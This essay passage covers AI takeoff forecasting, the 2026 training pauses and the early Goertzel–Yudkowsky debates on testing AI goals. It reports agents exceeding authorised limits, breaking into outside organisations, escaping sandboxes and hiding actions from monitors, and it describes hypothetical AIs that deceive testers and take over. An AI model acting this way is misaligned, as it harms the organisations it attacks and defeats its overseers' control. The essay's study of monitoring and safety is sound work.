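| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

(METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figure for GPT-5 may be slightly too high.)

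The time horizon rose steadily for years, giving a kind of warning that early seed-AI writers did not expect. It doubled about eight times in the three years covered by the table. But the growth rate has changed, which makes forecasting harder. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly tenfold a year. The post cautions that the faster rate could be a result of the tasks METR chose.

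The doubling rate greatly affects how long developers have to prepare. If AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, then a model with a 16-hour horizon is 3.4 doublings away. Those would take two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. But nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to the takeoff threshold. A model could do month-long tasks while each improvement it made led to very few others.

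By the time the horizon reached 16 hours, the test had run out of suitable tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, and in June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A model that succeeds at almost every task in the test would fail half the time only on longer tasks, which the test doesn't include. To extend the range, METR needs tasks that take people several days, and needs to find out how long skilled people take to do them.

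The public figures can also arrive late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers publicly available models and notes that METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. But Anthropic's recent acceleration showed up most clearly in models it had not released.

A test can be just as uninformative when scores are near the bottom of its range. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best AI model scored about 0.5% around the time of the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the fairest comparison with earlier models. It scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's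 own methods of managing the model's context.

The March score gave almost no sign of what would happen by September. A score can jump like this without an equally sudden change in ability. Suppose a model must get five steps right to solve a task. If it gets each step right 35% of the time, it solves 0.5% of tasks, and if that rises to 91%, it solves 62%. The foundation's scoring is more complicated than this, but a score that depends on several abilities at once can stay near zero until all of them are fairly good.

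The jump also did not mean that a takeoff had begun. People trained the models that produced it, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about its usual rate over the same period. Anyone who relied on ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm would have had a false alarm, much as Yudkowsky expected his counter to produce.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders suggest defining capability thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure that changes more smoothly. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is the inverse of the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. If the model gave the first piece a probability of one half and the second one eighth, the mean is one quarter and the perplexity is four. The model was then about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely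 options. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity can keep falling long after a model has solved every task in a test. Like Yudkowsky's counter, though, it can miss gains in capability, because a better scaffold can make an agent much more capable without improving its predictions. OpenAI would combine it with other tests. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and for the first threshold the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki had published eight days earlier, on 22 November. The mechanism resembles controlled ascent, but it depends on rival companies agreeing to stop at the same thresholds.

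### Thresholds for automated research

The leading developers already have safety policies that set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is roughly a lasting doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, set two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

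A twofold speed-up corresponds to a k of only 0.5 and a fivefold one to 0.8. If k rose slowly enough, both tests would give a warning before takeoff, and Anthropic's twofold test would do so much earlier. OpenAI's fivefold test is less useful because several months of sustained acceleration could take a company past the threshold before it had enough data to be sure. Neither test would help much if k jumped.

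Anthropic's threshold also shows how hard such an alarm is to read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in its public report in August 2026 but put it below twofold. In a private version that METR saw, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's own later estimate, of 1.9, had a margin of error that extended well above and below two. Measurements this imprecise can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, so someone has to decide what to do in the meantime.

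At present, it is mostly the company itself that decides what outsiders can see and whether to stop a training run. METR could study Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic invited it, on terms that let the company redact any non-public information. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control and has a section on input from outside experts, but giving input is not the same as having the power to stop a training run.

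Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to change this. In an essay of 30 November he called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for independent evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wanted to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

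### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work in 2026 so that their safeguards could catch up. These slowdowns are the closest real examples of controlled ascent, although people, rather than an AI, chose to slow down.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release | An attack by its agents, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, ended in August |
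| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model's limited access to the internet | 11 days, ended on 1 October |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model | No particular incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes for the company's first slowdown. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, because with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

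A threshold in a safety policy had therefore helped to slow a developer down before it released a model. But this threshold concerned hacking, not self-improvement. The other trigger came after the damage, when OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that had ended a week earlier and that Hugging Face had already made public.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

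This monitoring detects bad behaviour far better than a counter of improvements would, but it is slower to stop the agent. If both steps take their full time, an hour passes before anyone intervenes. That is quick enough for the agents of 2026, whose harmful acts unfolded over hours or days, but Yudkowsky designed his counter for a machine that could transform itself within that hour. The monitoring also needs much more computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing it watches, whereas the counter would have added almost none.

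During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, and that it said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet and hide it from its monitors.

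In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That flaw is a modern version of Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might disable its counter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

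The work in those 11 days was mainly about containment. Controlled ascent was meant to give programmers time to improve the AI's goals, which is slower work and harder to check. Anthropic's delay covers both, since the company wants to protect its model weights better and bring its models' behaviour closer to human intentions. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, but he did not announce a measure for deciding this.

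Anthropic had also slowed down to a lesser extent in the summer, when it halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Competition limits how long such a delay can last. WPXI reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. OpenAI also described its September pause as costly. Yudkowsky had expected public opinion to limit a controlled ascent, but in 2026 the companies worried more about their competitors.

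Amodei also proposed that each time a company trains a significantly more capable model, it should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. In Burtsev's model of AI research, the gains from feedback take at least 51 days to double if the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes 30 days. If the wait adds its full length to the cycle, a 14-day wait would raise this minimum to 75 days, and a 90-day wait would raise it to 205.

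The wait wouldn't bring the reproduction number below 1, so a takeoff could still happen, but people would have longer to notice it and respond. The wait would add less time than calculated if the company meanwhile kept making progress with its previous model. Regulators would also have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and an agent that improves its own scaffold might never produce a new model for them to assess.

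## Whether tests on a weaker system show what a stronger one will do

A waiting period gives developers time to test a new model before they use it to build the next one. The tests are useful only if a system's behaviour now is a good guide to how it will behave when it is more capable. Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about this on mailing lists in 2002 and 2003, before any such system existed.

Goertzel was building Novamente, a program he hoped would become a general intelligence. In a May 2002 message that Yudkowsky quoted and answered on SL4, Goertzel argued that it is very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system will stay stable. As an example, he said people had made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He expected the real study of AI goals to begin only when researchers had AIs of about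 "chimp intelligence" to experiment with.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel returned to the question on the AGI list in 2003. Yudkowsky summed up Goertzel's plan as raising a young AI, rewarding it for good behaviour and learning about AI morality along the way. Goertzel said this was almost right but made him sound too certain. He accepted that safety might require a systematic theory of AI morality, but thought he would have to experiment with AI systems to find out. He also doubted that anyone yet knew enough to write such a theory.

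Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was using experiments to judge whether experiments were enough. That works if a programmer's mistakes lead to surprising results. But some basic mistakes lead to what Yudkowsky called a "silent catastrophic failure", in which the AI does what the programmer expects at every stage until it is too powerful to correct.

### The selfish AI

His example is a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality comes down to rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer therefore builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation serves its own interests.

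While the AI is weak, it benefits from cooperating, because it gets most of its information from the programmer, who punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. It learns to behave well for selfish reasons, as the programmer's theory predicts, so each good result makes the programmer more confident.

The lessons also introduce the AI to deception, because the programmer can't fully explain why selfish agents cooperate without explaining how they guard against cheats. Eventually the AI is intelligent enough to see both of the programmer's mistakes. It could gain more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware than by trading with them, and its intelligence is growing much faster than the programmer thinks. It hides this growth and tells the programmer a plausible story about a prosperous future for humans and AIs. A year later it has converted the solar system into computers.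 Yudkowsky thought it would take much less than a year, but he knew that Goertzel expected slower growth.

Such an AI could pass every test. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 units to the AI, a successful takeover is worth 1,000 and a failed one −100. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 1,000p − 100(1 − p), which is more than 10 only if p is above 10%. Below that, the selfish AI behaves like a good one. Testers who watched its chance of success rise from 1% to 9% would see no change in its behaviour, and could not learn its motives by running more tests.

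An AI has to be quite sophisticated to hide bad motives during tests, though. It needs a goal that extends beyond the tests, an understanding of what its testers would do, and enough self-control never to attempt a takeover too early. Eurisko's H59 had none of these, and Lenat's team caught it. Goertzel's approach is reasonable if there is a long period in which AIs can have bad motives but are too clumsy to hide them. A takeoff lasting hours would leave developers almost no time to study AIs at that stage.

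In *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (September 2000), Yudkowsky had given readers the related problem of how programmers might detect an AI that tries to keep its original goals and realises it must do so secretly. He ruled out ad hoc patches and wanted the solution to be a basic feature of the AI's design or of the programmers' methods.

Later in 2003 Yudkowsky applied the silent-failure argument to Hibbard's proposal that an AI learn to value human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. He objected that this would "appear to work" until the AI could replace people with microscopic mannequins that displayed the right signs. Until then the AI wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because pleasing people would be the best way to get smiles.

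Hibbard answered that an intelligent AI would develop a model of the world in which happiness depended on things like family, freedom and good health. He compared it to a baby, whose feelings for its mother begin with warmth and milk and grow much richer. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard was right that a mind can develop rich values from simple signals. But an AI can also learn exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue smiles instead, because knowing what people want doesn't give it the same goal. Testers can't easily tell which goal it has while the same actions achieve both.

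### How small errors accumulate

Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, worried that an AI could become less Friendly without deception or a bad starting goal. He imagined an AI that modifies itself to stay Friendly but makes a small mistake, which leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It then uses this poorer judgement to choose its next modification. He thought such mistakes were almost inevitable and might accumulate.

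Goertzel thought it would be very hard to ensure that the AI never changed its concept of Friendliness, even if the programmers told it not to. In Novamente, a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, and those concepts also change as the AI modifies itself, so the part labelled "Friendliness" could stay the same while its meaning shifted.

Suppose the AI loses 1% of its remaining accuracy in judging Friendliness with each round of self-modification. After 100 rounds, it has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original accuracy. Now suppose that people correct the AI after each round and restore a fixed share of the accuracy it has lost so far.

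| Share restored after each round | Accuracy after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Even a weak correction stops the decline, because it restores more accuracy when more has been lost. The losses may also be smaller than the first row suggests. If the errors are random in direction, they partly cancel, and 100 errors of 1% typically add up to only about 10%.

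Goertzel proposed continually correcting the AI in this way by keeping it in regular contact with Friendly humans, because people who interact often tend to understand concepts in the same way. He admitted that this was "not a demonstrable panacea".

The table also assumes that people can see every kind of error. If they repair nine-tenths of each round's loss but never notice the rest, the AI still loses 0.1% of its accuracy each round, which leaves it with 90% after 100 rounds but only 37% after 1,000. Human repairs slow the decline but don't stop it, because the tests can't detect the remaining errors.

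Correction must also keep up with the AI. If a program went through 1,000 rounds of self-modification overnight and lost 1% of its remaining accuracy in each, it would end up with almost none of its original accuracy.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with a drifting physical system. He thought of a Friendly AI as a mind that makes choices and tries to improve itself, and he argued that programmers who saw only random drift would overlook the forces that kept it on course. In the table's terms, the AI would correct itself. That could work, but the AI would have to use its flawed judgement to find the flaws in that judgement.

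Yudkowsky was more worried that goals would be too stable. In February 2002 he wrote that, without some additional design, an AI would keep even a stupid or mistaken goal forever, because it would judge any change to the goal by the goal itself. For example, an AI that wants as many smiles as possible would reject a change that made it care about happiness, since the change would lead to fewer smiles. He proposed that the AI treat its current goals as an approximation of the right ones, so that it could correct its mistakes.

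By December 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing that a simple reinforcement-learning system, which learns from rewards, "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself. His correspondent, apparently Hibbard, welcomed this because it would lock the AI into serving human happiness, and pointed out that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection.

The two worries are compatible. An AI might refuse every deliberate change to its goals while accidental errors altered what those goals meant in practice. It would then resist the corrections that could stop this drift.

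### Disagreement about which goals would last

In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) thought it extremely likely that Yudkowsky's goal system would fail under self-modification, and believed Yudkowsky thought it fairly unlikely. Goertzel acknowledged that nobody had the mathematics to settle the matter.

His estimate came from a theory about how minds organise themselves. He thought the most abstract ideas naturally end up at the top and control the more concrete ones below. A value such as respect for life could therefore sit at the top, with rules about particular creatures under it. Friendliness to humans seemed to him too concrete for that position, and unnatural for a mind very unlike ours. He expected an AI to rearrange its values as it modified itself, so Friendliness might lose its place.

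Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, replied that goals tend to involve concepts of middling abstraction, which are the easiest to picture and act on. For instance, "chair" is easier to picture than "furniture". He also thought an AI could keep very abstract goals stable as long as the goals had known connections to concrete things and the AI kept getting feedback on them. The feedback could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

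They agreed more on the remedy than on the theory, since both relied on continued human feedback. But the selfish AI would also accept the feedback and use it to learn which answers the programmer wanted to hear. Feedback can stabilise a good goal, but programmers also need a way to tell whether the AI has one.

Goertzel later became somewhat more hopeful. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) used "goal drift" to mean an AI gradually ending up with different goals as an accidental result of rewriting its code. He treated each rewrite as a mathematical function that turns one set of goals into the next, and asked which goals would survive many repetitions. He tentatively concluded that some goals people care about might plausibly survive, but stressed that he had proved nothing and that the severity of the problem remained unresolved.

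Part of the paper discusses giving an AI the additional goal of preserving its original ones. A reader, Nick Tarleton, objected that the AI would then spend resources on defending its goals instead of achieving them. He argued that an intelligent AI would keep a goal anyway if that was the best way to achieve it. This argument assumes that the AI can foresee the effects of its changes, but Goertzel was worried about accidental ones.

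### Theory or experiment first

Yudkowsky proposed a practical test of his argument in the 2003 exchange. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but anyone can reason about what it would do. For example, if people reward it by pressing a button, it will please them until it has a better way to get the reward, such as seizing the button.

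Yudkowsky asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if his plan for raising an AI would lead to disaster when applied to AIXI and he had failed to notice. AIXI suited the exercise because nobody could escape an objection by promising to add a feature later. Goertzel replied that he had no time to study AIXI and that his team understood Novamente far better. The exercise could have revealed a flaw in his reasoning, but passing it would not have shown that Novamente was safe.

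Goertzel complained that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that AI morality was as unlikely to go right by accident as he claimed, and Yudkowsky agreed. He said his conclusion rested on an unwritten theory that would take a book to explain. He also accepted that he couldn't formally prove silent failure would occur, because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make. His evidence was that every mistake about AI morality he had encountered could lead to silent failure.

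In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising how disastrous they would have been. He had argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking, but now thought he had been able to argue this only because he didn't understand the danger. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

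Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited for a solution would probably not be first. Another commenter answered that there was no point in being first with a plan that led to disaster.

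Legg's objection about design has held up well. The debate of 2002 and 2003 was mostly about programs whose goals were in a specific part of the code, whereas a language model's tendencies are spread through billions of weights that no programmer wrote. A theory of Friendliness completed in 2003 might not have applied to language models.

Theory can still help researchers design better experiments. For example, they could train a weak AI to have a selfish goal and to cooperate only when doing so serves that goal. They could then give testers this AI and a similar one that lacks the selfish goal, without telling them what to look for. If the testers can't tell the two apart, their tests would also miss a selfish AI that someone had created by accident. This experiment doesn't require a dangerous system, so it suits Goertzel's approach, but the idea for it comes from Yudkowsky's argument.

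### Models that recognise a test

Yudkowsky's selfish AI behaves well only when doing so serves its interests, so it must be able to recognise those situations. One part of this ability is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run.

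They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test. A model's test results can therefore improve while its behaviour outside tests stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the rate falls to 8.1%, and at 90% it falls to 1.9%. In all three cases the model would still misbehave 10% of the time in ordinary use if it didn't suspect a test.

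Evaluation awareness doesn't show that a model has a hidden goal. Many tests are artificial, and a capable model may notice this. People also tend to behave better when they know someone is watching, usually without plotting anything. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI behaves well in tests *in order to* do something else later, and counting the tests a model recognises can't establish that motive.

The finding gives some support to both men. Researchers discovered the problem by experimenting, as Goertzel hoped they would. But it is a problem with the experiments themselves. If it grows with capability, tests will become less reliable as they become more important. Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness from what a model writes while reasoning, so they may miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

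### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked.

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April. In both companies' cases, agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, but they had not redesigned themselves, and the developers regained control.

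These failures were quite unlike the selfish AI's, because an AI that was waiting until it could win would have avoided an attack that people were bound to notice. The agents' apparent interest in the scorer makes them more like H59, which pursued a measure of success in a way its makers had not intended. The failures suggest that clumsy misbehaviour can appear before an AI is able to hide it, which Goertzel's approach requires. But the same models may also have had faults that nobody noticed.

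The incidents also undermine Goertzel's assumption that early systems would be safe enough to experiment on. The agents were far from a takeoff, but experimenting on them still harmed outsiders.

OpenAI's tests of a later model were more successful. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model, and acted on it even though a delay was costly.

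But OpenAI discovered this by testing GPT-6.1 Astra itself, not by predicting it from tests on a weaker model. In a takeoff lasting hours, developers might have no chance to test the stronger system. When each new model takes weeks or months to train, developers can test every one, and they only have to predict behaviour across a small increase in ability each time. A large jump between models would make prediction harder, and testing the new model is safe only if the developers can contain it.

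### A different route to lost control

The early argument for infrahuman takeoff was that a system below human level could escape its developers' control by improving itself. In 2026, agents that were still below human level but very good at hacking exceeded their authorised limits using abilities their developers had trained into them.

A system below human level can therefore escape its developers' control temporarily without improving itself. A safeguard designed only to detect a takeoff, such as Yudkowsky's counter of improvements, would not have detected any of these incidents. Limiting what agents can access and monitoring what they do would address the danger more directly.

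The incidents are not evidence that an infrahuman takeoff is likely, since none of them involved improvements that led to further improvements. But they suggest why self-improvement mattered so much to the early argument. The agents did not become more capable while they were acting outside their permitted limits, so their developers could investigate, stop them and repair the safeguards. If the agents had been improving themselves, each day of delay would have made them harder to stop.
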